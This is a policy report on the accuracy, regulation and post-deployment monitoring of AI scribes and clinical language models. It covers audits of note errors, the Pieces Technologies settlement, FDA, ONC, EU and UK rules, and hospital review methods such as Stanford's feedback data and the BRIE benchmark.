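The audit *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) was stricter about what counted as an error and covered newer products. The researchers, who work at an AI-evaluation company, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three scribes in June and August 2026. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, and two other AI reviews tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no patient record, so they sometimes guessed a name or date that a hospital's software would have filled in. Excluding those guesses, the figure was 24.8%.

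Two of the three products wrote invented physical examinations into their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash under examination findings. Another note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, when the patient's name was inaudible.

These rates depend heavily on the standard used to count errors. Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, and the share of suspected errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore can't compare one company's published error rate with another's unless both used the same method.

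Human notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of physicians' own notes on the same visits. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human-Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes produced lower-quality notes than 18 human note-takers on five simulated cases. Both results suggest that scribes add errors, but fewer than the raw rates imply.

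### Ontario's approved scribes

Ontario tested AI scribes before approving them but gave the results little weight. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes how officials had 20 companies' products write notes on two simulated conversations. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that all 20 had at least one problem. More than half recorded incorrect medical information, 45% invented something and 30% left something out.

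Ontario approved all 20 AI scribes. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a bid's score, while a presence in Ontario could count for 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) concluded that the province had not evaluated the scribes adequately.

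Will Falk, a health consultant, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute says the products were more recent, dating from the period up to summer 2025. Newer systems may well make fewer mistakes, but Fox and colleagues' results show that products on sale in August 2026 still made serious ones. Two conversations are also too few to rank the companies, because a scribe that makes an error in one note out of three has a 44% chance of producing two notes without any.

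### Why clinician review is an imperfect check

Hospitals rely on the clinician who signs an AI scribe's note to correct it. Clinicians can more easily catch errors that look odd, such as a note that calls the patient Gemzar, the name of a cancer drug, than omissions, which they have to notice from memory. Topaz told The Hospitalist that omissions are harder to spot than invented details because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

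Clinicians are much better at confirming an error than at finding one. When Fox and colleagues showed a physician 21 of their findings alongside the transcripts, the physician agreed with 20. They also cite a company's study of 385 consultations in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. The automated reviewer may have been too strict, but the clinicians probably missed some errors.

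Checking the notes also takes time, which the scribe is supposed to save. A saving of 16 minutes a day over 20 visits is 48 seconds per visit. If a doctor spent an extra minute comparing each note with the transcript, the saving would disappear. Sucharitrak describes this as moving work from writing to oversight.

It is hard to tell from the notes how much physicians check the drafts. At Davis, the company reported that physicians had made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 drafts for which it had data. They may have read those drafts carefully and found nothing to fix, since they found no problem worth reporting in most drafts. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, which probably reflects differences in how closely they read as well as in how they like to write.

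CP24 (2026) reports that Ontario did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note, and that the auditor recommended building that step into the software. This would at least remind doctors to read the draft, though a doctor in a hurry could still confirm without reading it.

### A small error rate across a whole health system

The Davis health system has about 1.9 million patient encounters a year. The following estimate applies the pilot's results to that number.

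| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year | 1,900,000 | Reported |
| Share documented with a scribe | 30% | Assumed; close to the UCLA trial |
| Draft notes per year | 570,000 | Calculated |
| Drafts with a potentially serious error | 5.3% | Davis pilot |
| Such drafts per year | 30,200 | Calculated |
| Share that clinicians correct | 90% | Assumed |
| Signed notes with such an error per year | 3,000 | Calculated |

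The assumption about how many of these drafts clinicians correct matters most. If they correct 99%, about 300 errors a year remain, and if they correct half, about 15,100 remain. The 5.3% is also uncertain because the sample contained only 19 such drafts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 8.2%, and that range doesn't account for the physicians being volunteers who judged their own notes.

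Most of the remaining errors would probably harm nobody. A wrong dose in a note does little damage if the prescription is right, and a patient may correct a false diagnosis at the next visit. Nobody has measured what share of these errors leads to harm, so the estimate can only count errors in signed notes.

### Are scribes low-risk?

The case for adopting scribes first and studying them in use is reasonable. A scribe does not choose a treatment, and a clinician sees its output before it enters the record. Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for procurement, replied to the auditor that doctors make any final decisions about medicines. Most scribes fall outside the rules for medical devices for much the same reason. Scribe companies also change their software without notice. Afshar and Baumann warn that a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2, so a trial finished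 before launch could soon be out of date.

The weakness in this argument is that a note is still used after the visit. The next doctor may rely on its list of allergies, and staff may copy a false statement forward for years, as they do with other text in the record. Hospitals and insurers also use notes for billing. The Wisconsin results were encouraging on this point, because diagnosis codes matched the documentation better for AI notes (6.87 out of 10) than for human ones (5.94). But if an AI note describes an examination that never happened, the clinic could charge for it.

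Other models also take these notes as input. If a scribe attributes a relative's heroin use to the patient, the Wisconsin opioid screener could raise an alert about the wrong person. A clinician reviewing the note would have no reason to consider that risk.

Hospitals can also run a trial of scribes while using them. UCLA randomised its physicians during an ordinary purchasing decision and finished the trial in two months. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* presents the Wisconsin trial as a pathway other health systems can follow. A hospital that can't give everyone a scribe at once could choose at random who goes first, at little extra cost.

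### Measured harm and feared harm

Researchers have measured little harm so far. In the UCLA trial, physicians used a scribe in about 15,250 visits and reported one mild adverse event. They also said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The Davis physicians rated how much harm an error could do if it stayed in the note, but did not follow patients to see whether any harm occurred. Neither the audit by Fox and colleagues nor the Ontario tests involved real patients.

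The true rate of serious events could be higher than the UCLA figure suggests. Even if no serious events occur in 15,250 visits, the rate could be as high as about one in 5,000. At the assumed level of use in Davis, that would be about 110 serious events a year. The trial also relied on physicians to notice and report problems. If a scribe leaves out a patient's weight loss and another doctor makes a delayed diagnosis of cancer the following year, neither doctor is likely to connect the delay to the omission.

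A better trial would compare signed notes with recordings of the visits, both for clinicians with a scribe and for those without one. Hospitals would need patients' permission to record the visits without a scribe, which they would otherwise have no reason to record. The comparison would show how many errors remain after review and whether clinicians' notes contain more errors when they use a scribe. Researchers could then follow the errors most likely to cause harm, such as wrong allergies and doses, to see whether anyone acted on them.

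## What the law requires before clinical text software is sold

American companies can sell much of the software that writes or summarises medical notes without first showing a regulator that it works, because the law exempts many of these products from medical device rules. European and British rules cover more of them but rarely require a trial that measures patients' health. In the best-known American dispute over such a product's accuracy, Texas relied on consumer law, and hospitals were already using the software by then.

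### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' records and drafted clinical notes. At least four Texas hospitals used it and sent the company patient data in real time. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations (incorrect or misleading output) below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" hallucinations below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure.

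In September 2024, the state announced a settlement. The state alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety, which could violate the Texas law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had not misrepresented its error rate. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the allegations.

Pieces paid no money. Holland & Knight (2024) reports that the agreement requires clear and conspicuous disclosures about such metrics. *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, by the law firm Manatt, describes stricter requirements for the company's future marketing and treats the case as a reminder that states can regulate AI without passing new laws.

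Consumer law of this kind mainly concerns what a company says about its product. Texas could challenge Pieces because the company had published a number. The state would have had much less to investigate if a competitor had sold a worse product and published nothing.

### What "less than 1 per 100,000" could mean

A hospital can't interpret an advertised rate of severe errors without knowing what the company counted. Suppose a hospital's software writes 400 summaries a day, or 146,000 a year, and each has ten sentences and 200 words. The same rate allows very different numbers of severe errors depending on whether it is per summary, per sentence or per word.

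| The rate is 1 severe error per 100,000 | Severe errors per year |
|---|---|
| Summaries | 1 or 2 |
| Sentences | about 15 |
| Words | about 290 |

The definition of an error matters just as much. If a summary omits that a patient takes a blood thinner, a company might not call that a hallucination, because the software invented nothing. People can also disagree about which errors are "severe". In the audit of three scribes described earlier, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained an error, depending on how strict the reviewers were.

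To show with 95% confidence that the rate of severe errors is below 1 per 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If it found one, it would have to check about 474,000 in total. At five minutes per summary, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person. The company could check the summaries with software, or count only the errors that clinicians report, but either method would miss some errors.

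For comparison, physicians at Davis judged that 5.3% of their scribe's drafts, or 5,300 per 100,000, contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. A scribe and a record summariser do different jobs, so Pieces' software may have made fewer serious errors. But a gap of more than a thousandfold suggests that the two figures measure different things. To compare them, a buyer would need to know how each one defines an error, what its denominator is and how the software was tested.

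### When decision-support software is a medical device

Under American law, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. This can include software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some kinds of clinical decision support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the exclusion in its revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026).

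Software has to meet all four criteria to qualify for the exclusion, as the law firm Frier Levitt points out.

| Criterion | What the software must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Input | Avoid processing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from other measuring equipment |
| 2. Information | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines |
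| 3. Advice | Support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment |
| 4. Explanation | Let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software |

The third criterion mentions health professionals, so the exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly. The training organisation CITI Program describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory".

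The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version it replaced. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. The software is not exempt, so the agency could return to a stricter policy without a new law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, and that the guidance does not specifically mention AI, although the FDA commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

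The four criteria concern the software's purpose and design, not its accuracy, so a summariser that makes mistakes in one record in ten can meet them as easily as one that makes mistakes in one in a thousand. A product that meets all four does not need FDA review before sale.

The fourth criterion is also based on the assumption that doctors are safer if they can see why the software recommends something. This seems sensible, but a supporting source can also make bad advice more convincing, as it did in the experiment with 46 physicians described earlier. The legal test is whether the company designed the software so that doctors can check its advice, regardless of whether they do.

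### A scribe, a summariser and a risk alert

The FDA would look at the details of a particular product, so the following is only a reading of the criteria.

An ordinary scribe records what people said in a consultation and makes no recommendation about diagnosis or treatment, so it probably isn't a medical device and the four criteria hardly matter. Its audio recording would probably meet the first criterion anyway, because the scribe uses it to transcribe speech, not to measure anything about the patient's body. A feature that listened for signs of depression in the patient's voice would probably fail that criterion. If the scribe suggested diagnoses from the transcript, it would become decision support and would have to meet the other criteria too.

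A note summariser such as the one Pieces sold should meet the first two criteria, because it reads text and displays medical information to professionals. Whether it gives advice depends on what it writes. "Three previous admissions for heart failure" only describes the record, but "consider increasing the diuretic" is a recommendation. The company could help the software meet the fourth criterion by linking each statement to the note it came from. Doctors could then check each statement, though the links would not show them what the summary had left out.

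A **risk alert** is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose a company sold the Wisconsin opioid screener to other hospitals. The screener reads only text and recommends an addiction consultation to a clinician, so it appears to meet the first three criteria. But its neural network combines many medical codes into one probability. If the alert displayed only the result, a doctor could reread the notes and form their own opinion but could not review the basis for the software's recommendation, so the alert would probably fail the fourth criterion. Listing the phrases that contributed most to the score would help, as long as the list reflected how the network reached it.

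A company can therefore influence which rules apply by changing how it describes and presents its product, even if the model stays the same. This is partly intended, since a model is less risky when it only retrieves old notes than when it recommends a drug. But a summariser can cause harm without recommending anything. If it wrongly states that a patient has no allergies, the doctor may prescribe a drug that the patient is allergic to.

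### What FDA clearance shows

Software that counts as a device usually needs FDA clearance before sale, but getting clearance rarely involves a trial on patients. Most companies use the 510(k) pathway, which requires them to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. A device without a suitable predicate can go through the De Novo pathway, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The strictest pathway, premarket approval, is for high-risk devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices up to 2023, of which 668 (96.7%) used the 510(k) pathway, 20 used De Novo and three used premarket approval. Randomised trials were reported for only six of the 691.

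In a hypothetical series of 510(k) clearances, a company could test software that detects bleeding on brain scans on 300 stored scans, and the FDA clears it. Three years later, a competitor shows that its software detects bleeding about as well as the first product. A third company then uses the second product as its predicate. All three products may be accurate and their tests sound, but nobody has found out whether patients survive more often when a hospital uses any of them, and no later company in the series has to find out.

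Companies reported no clinical testing for 22.8% of the AI bone and joint devices reviewed in *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, relying instead on similarity to a predicate (a device already legally on the market). They reported a retrospective analysis for another 68.6% and a formal clinical trial for only 8.6%.

The largest recent count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026), covers every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

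| Stage | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial mainly measured patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes included death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another substitute for patients' health, and three measured processes such as workflow. Most were small, with 25 enrolling about 500 people or fewer. The count of 34 may be slightly too high, because the paper's breakdown of study designs lists four of the trials as retrospective.

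The search probably missed some trials, though. Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial registration numbers from the FDA's summaries of cleared devices, which would not normally include a trial that began after clearance. Their automated search of the medical literature could also miss a paper that described the device under another name. If they found only one in ten of the devices with patient-centred trials, the true number would be 30, or 2.2%.

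Some devices also have less need for such a trial. If software measures kidney volume as accurately as a radiologist but faster, a hospital may reasonably buy it to save time. The study also cannot show that the evidence for AI is unusually weak, because it has no comparison group of devices without AI. Many of those devices also reach the market through the 510(k) pathway.

For clinical NLP, this evidence is indirect. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices (78%), and only three of the radiology devices had a registered trial. Imaging dominates partly because software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion of the decision-support test and so cannot use the exclusion, whereas software that reads notes often can. The FDA's list is therefore a poor sample of the text models in use. Even the reviewed products seldom have evidence that they improve health, and text products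 that avoid review don't have to meet even the standard that review sets.

The Epic Sepsis Model is one such product. It predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, mainly from coded data, and Epic did not need FDA clearance to supply it. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside test in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. More than half of American hospitals were using it by then.

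The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, the day after it issued the new decision-support guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Companies must still meet the requirements of whichever pathway they use.

### The American rule on describing a model

Separate federal rules apply to the record software in which many of these models run. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies EHRs, and hospitals need a certified one to take part in certain Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had a certified EHR, according to the Federal Register (2025).

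Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these facts cover:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients
- its known risks and limits
- its training data
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
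- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The rule was broader than the FDA's definition of a device. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that it covered decision-support technology that learned from training data, whatever its level of risk. It would have covered a readmission model like NYUTron if the model came with certified software, but not a set of handwritten rules, because those are not learned from data.

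The rule did not require good results. A developer could comply by stating that it had tested its model only on old records from one hospital, but a buyer would at least have known that.

ONC is removing these requirements through a rule called HTI-5, which it finalised on 26 October 2026. The US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December, so the old requirements were still in force in early December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that HTI-5 also removes the duty to review and update the information regularly. The expected saving of $1.55 billion comes from the whole rule, which removes 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so dropping the AI descriptions accounts for only part of it.

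ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination already address algorithm safety. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change.

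ONC is probably right that a busy doctor has little use for 31 facts about an alert. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. These staff need the information before buying and again when the model changes. The argument about the FDA is also weak for software the FDA does not review. Nonalgorithmic says the rule against discrimination will be the only federal safeguard left for many of these tools. A hospital can still demand the information in its contract, but a small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get it.

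### European and British rules

The EU has no exclusion like the American one for software that explains its recommendations. Under its Medical Device Regulation, an independent organisation must generally review software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment before it can be sold. The company must submit a clinical evaluation, but it can often rely on existing studies instead of running a new trial. The Wisconsin alert would probably need this review even if it displayed its reasons. A tool that only stores or transmits notes would not need the review.

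The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation and human oversight. The Act came into force in August 2024, but most of these duties do not apply yet. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a political agreement in May 2026 settled a dispute over AI medical devices by keeping them in the high-risk category, at least for now. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the delay became law, describes a separate proposal that would remove all of them from the category, though the European Commission could later put them back.

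The same agreement postponed the duties, and the EU adopted the final text in June 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the meantime, so AI devices are not unregulated until 2028.

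The rules are less clear for AI scribes. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that scribes could qualify as low-risk administrative tools, but that many European healthcare providers are waiting to use them because of the uncertainty.

In the UK, NHS England issued guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025. It distinguishes products that only transcribe speech from those that use generative AI to summarise it. The second group, which includes most scribes now on sale, is likely to count as medical devices. Under the guidance, NHS organisations should buy only scribes with at least Class I status, the lowest-risk class. For most Class I products, the company itself declares that the product meets the requirements and registers with the regulator, and no outside body reviews the evidence. The supplier and the hospital must also each assess the clinical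 risks and record how they will control them.

This is stricter than the American approach, under which the same scribe might not count as a device. But a British hospital could still buy a scribe that nobody had compared with ordinary note-taking. The guidance makes the company and the hospital consider what could go wrong, which should catch some problems, but it does not establish how often problems occur.

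### Should companies have to prove more before selling?

The best argument for stricter rules is that hospitals are poorly equipped to test the software. A company can test its software once and give the results to all its customers. If it doesn't, each hospital has to run its own tests or trust the advertising, and a company that reports an honest error rate of 5% may lose sales to one that advertises 0.001%. Better evidence would also be hard to get later, because a company that already has thousands of customers gains little from a trial that might show no benefit.

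Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages for AI devices:

1. Before clearance, companies would test the device on varied stored data and report results by patient group.
2. Around the time of clearance, they would run a study of at least 500 people in ordinary clinical work.
3. After clearance, they would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 people and measure patients' health.

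The last stage has the right aim, but 2,000 patients would often be too few. That could be enough in intensive care, where deaths are common, but the Penda trial in primary care was inconclusive with more than 9,000. A company could run the required trial, find no clear difference, and leave hospitals knowing little more about whether the product helps. The required number should depend on how common the outcome is and the smallest benefit that would be worthwhile.

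Critics of stricter rules point to what is lost by waiting. If a scribe saves each clinician 16 minutes a day, as the large study of five health systems found, 1,000 clinicians would lose about 59,000 hours in a one-year delay (220 working days). Outcome trials are also expensive, which favours large companies, and software may change several times before a trial ends. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that were not in the law and held back useful software. The hesitation over scribes in Europe suggests that unclear rules can delay even products that those rules might allow.

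These objections are strong against requiring a large outcome trial for every product. They are much weaker against requiring companies to publish an error rate with its definition, denominator and test method, since a responsible company would already have this information. A randomised trial can also take less than a year, as UCLA showed by finishing its comparison of two scribes in two months. It would make sense to ask for more evidence from software that recommends treatment than from software that drafts notes, and to let some products go on sale while a trial is under way.

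American policy is moving away from even the cheaper requirements. The HTI-5 rule ends companies' duty to tell hospitals what testing they have done. The old rule never required them to run an expensive trial.

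## Checking a language model after it goes live in a hospital

The law seldom requires companies to show how well their text software works, so hospitals do much of the checking, often after staff have started using the software. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) followed an LLM at Stanford's medical centre that answers staff's questions about patients. They predicted with moderate success which answers staff would reject. But staff can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, so hospitals also need to check the answers against patients' records.

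### A chat tool inside the patient record

The tool is part of Stanford's electronic health record system. A doctor or nurse types a request, such as a summary of a patient's heart problems, and the software sends it with the patient's record to GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini. The user can then give the response a thumbs up or thumbs down and add a comment.

Staff used the tool 74,729 times between September 2025 and 11 April 2026 but rated only 1,196 answers (1.6%). The researchers kept the first question of each conversation and removed incomplete entries and deliberate tests, which left 878 ratings. A third of these were rejections.

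| Group | Rated answers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 346 | 32.9% |
| Registered nurses | 189 | 31.7% |
| Nurse practitioners | 142 | 16.9% |
| Patient flow coordinators | 48 | 68.8% |
| All users of GPT-4o mini | 324 | 46.6% |
| All users of GPT-4.1 mini | 554 | 25.5% |

The difference was largest in cardiology, where physicians rejected nine of ten answers and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained that a summary left out the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and the reason for the admission. Unell and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may need only a general summary. The nurse practitioners may also have asked easier questions.

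### Predicting a rejection

The researchers used logistic regression, a simple method that weights each piece of information and combines them into a probability. Its inputs were the wording of the question, the user's job and department, and which LLM would answer. All of these are available before the LLM responds, so a hospital could act on the prediction first.

They built the predictor on the first 12 weeks of ratings and tested it on the next 19 weeks. After each week, they added the new ratings to the training data and retrained the predictor. Its AUROC was 0.719 on 427 answers, 168 of which users had rejected.

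The wording of the question added almost nothing to the prediction. Without it, the AUROC was 0.715, while a predictor that used only the wording scored 0.618. The predictor had mostly learned which user groups tend to reject answers and which LLM's answers they tend to reject. This could help a hospital find departments where the tool works poorly, but it would rarely distinguish a risky question from a safe one asked by the same nurse.

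| Threshold | Questions flagged, of 427 | Rejections caught, of 168 | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 25 | 22 (13%) | 88% |
| 0.365 | 263 | 138 (82%) | 52% |
| 0.102 | 415 | 167 (99%) | 40% |

Unell and colleagues propose a high threshold for withholding answers and a low one for triggering extra checks. But the lowest threshold flags 97% of questions, so a hospital using it might as well check every answer. They calculated these results from the tool's logs and did not test either use with staff.

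### What a thumbs-up measures

A rating records what the user thought of an answer just after reading it. Someone may give a correct answer a low rating because it is too long, or a wrong answer a high rating because they haven't read the record themselves. For example, suppose a doctor asks whether a patient has ever reacted badly to the dye used in scans. If the LLM misses a note from 2019 and answers that the record shows no reaction, the doctor may click thumbs up because the answer saved ten minutes and they don't know about the note.

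People who rate answers may also differ from those who don't. Residents (doctors in training) used the tool often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often.

These problems make trends hard to interpret. Users rejected about 27% of rated answers in the first 12 weeks and 39% in the test period. The answers may have got worse, the questions may have got harder, or annoyed users may have become more likely to rate answers. The difference between the two LLMs is also uncertain because the researchers do not report randomly assigning questions to the models.

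### BRIE: finding what an answer leaves out

To spot an omission, a reviewer has to know what a complete answer would contain. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this, the Benchmark for Retrieving Information in EHRs (BRIE), built from Stanford's notes. Public benchmarks go out of date and can end up in LLMs' training data, so the researchers designed BRIE to produce new questions from new patients.

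It makes a question in three steps:

1. The software takes a patient's most recent hospital admission and collects all the notes written before it.
2. An LLM extracts the facts from those notes and removes duplicates.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads these facts and the admission note, then writes questions that the admitting doctor might ask. The answers must come entirely from the older facts.

Nineteen clinicians helped check the method. The first run produced 675 questions about 68 patients, who had a median of 400 notes. Two physicians reviewed each question. They judged 84% of the questions clinically relevant and 92% of the answers consistent with the record. The researchers kept 508 questions.

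They then tested nine LLMs with five ways of supplying the record. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 with the most recent notes, included 78% of the facts in the reference answers, and the worst included 28%. A typical reference answer has five facts, so even the best combination left out about one per answer.

Invented statements were much rarer. In answers to a sample of 50 questions, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the LLMs' statements. Even at that rate, about 8% of answers with ten statements would contain at least one unsupported statement, if errors occur independently.

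In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked about the most recent urinary infection of a patient who had come in with a kidney infection. It confused separate admissions and missed the laboratory report, so its answer did not name the bacterium or the antibiotics that worked against it. When the software first searched the record for relevant passages, the model found both. But searching did not solve the problem in general, as all five methods did worse on questions that required facts from several visits, with average drops of 10 to 20 percentage points.

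BRIE probably overstates how many omissions matter. It counts every fact equally, so leaving out a childhood operation lowers the score as much as leaving out an allergy. Physicians also found more than one valid interpretation for 87 of 100 sampled questions, and the share of facts included rose by 12 percentage points when each response was scored against the interpretation that suited it best.

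To test whether BRIE could stay current, the researchers generated 1,000 questions from 2026 admissions without having clinicians check them. One LLM's answers included 70% of the facts on the new set and 73% on the original, so the new questions were about as hard. Another hospital would still need its own clinicians to check a sample, because its notes may be organised differently.

### A monitoring routine

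A benchmark like BRIE can test an LLM before launch and after each update, but it does not show what staff ask or which answers they receive. For that, a hospital has to review real answers. A hospital whose staff ask 10,000 questions a month could do it this way:

1. Save each question and answer, along with the notes the LLM received, the user's job and department, and the model version.
2. Draw a random sample from all the answers, including those nobody rated. Review the thumbs-down answers as well, but report them separately.
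3. Ask a clinician to read the patient's record and list the important facts before looking at the answer. The clinician then records any inventions and omissions and how serious they are.
4. Have a second clinician grade some of the same answers, to check that they agree on what counts as serious.
5. Compare the results by department, patient group and model version with limits that the hospital set in advance.

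The third step takes the most time, especially for patients with hundreds of notes. An LLM could do some of the grading, as one did for BRIE, but clinicians would have to check its grades regularly.

The American Heart Association recommends matching the amount of checking to the risk, so a tool that finds old letters would need fewer reviews than one that suggests drug doses. *Top Things to Know*, the association's summary of its 2025 advisory, warns that existing monitoring methods are often too burdensome for hospitals with few resources.

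### How many answers to review

Suppose the hospital will accept serious errors in no more than 1% of answers. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n answers would be:

0.99ⁿ

If a model makes serious errors in 1% of its answers, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen answers is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. If reviewers check 299 answers and find no serious errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If they find one, they need 473 answers in total for the same confidence, and if they find two, they need 628.

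| Serious errors in 300 answers | What the hospital can conclude | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is below 1% | Keep using the tool |
| 1 to 6 | The rate could be above or below 1% | Review more answers |
| 7 or more | The rate is above 1% | Withdraw the tool |

A good tool will often fall in the middle row. If its true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. The hospital should plan time for a second round of reviews so that it doesn't treat one error as proof of failure, but it shouldn't wait for seven errors if the first one nearly kills a patient.

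The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they miss half, finding none in 300 answers shows only that the rate is below about 2%.

At ten minutes per answer, 300 reviews take 50 hours. Those reviews cover the hospital as a whole, but a department with unusual patients could have a much higher error rate. Checking each of ten departments to the same standard would take 500 hours, so most hospitals would have to focus on the departments where errors are most dangerous.

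### When the model changes

These results apply only to the version that produced the answers. If the company replaces the LLM, the hospital has to start counting again.

Comparing two versions takes more answers than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 2%, the hospital would need about 2,300 answers from each version. If the new version were worse, staff would have used it for weeks before the hospital had enough answers to compare.

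A more practical method is to keep a few hundred questions with checked answers and run the questions through the old and new versions of the model before staff see the new one. Reviewers can then focus on the questions that the two versions answer differently. The set should include questions that caused errors before, plus some new ones, since staff may start asking about different things. The hospital can only do this if the company announces updates in advance and lets the hospital keep the old version during testing.

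A model that does better on average still needs the test. GPT-4.1 mini had a much lower rejection rate than GPT-4o mini at Stanford, but it could still be worse at a particular task, such as reading cancer treatment histories.

### How many hospitals test their tools

In the newest survey, UPMC (2026), a Pittsburgh health system, and the research firm KLAS found that 92% of the health system leaders they surveyed evaluate other companies' AI tools before using them. The methods ranged from formal protocols to small pilots and informal checks, and only 44% had a dedicated testing platform. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, adds that 63% described their AI strategy as "developing" or ad hoc and 4% as advanced.

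The most detailed national figures on local testing are older and cover only predictive models, such as those that predict readmission. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a federally funded survey of American hospitals. The percentages below are for hospitals that used such models in 2024.

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Hospital did not know |
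|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

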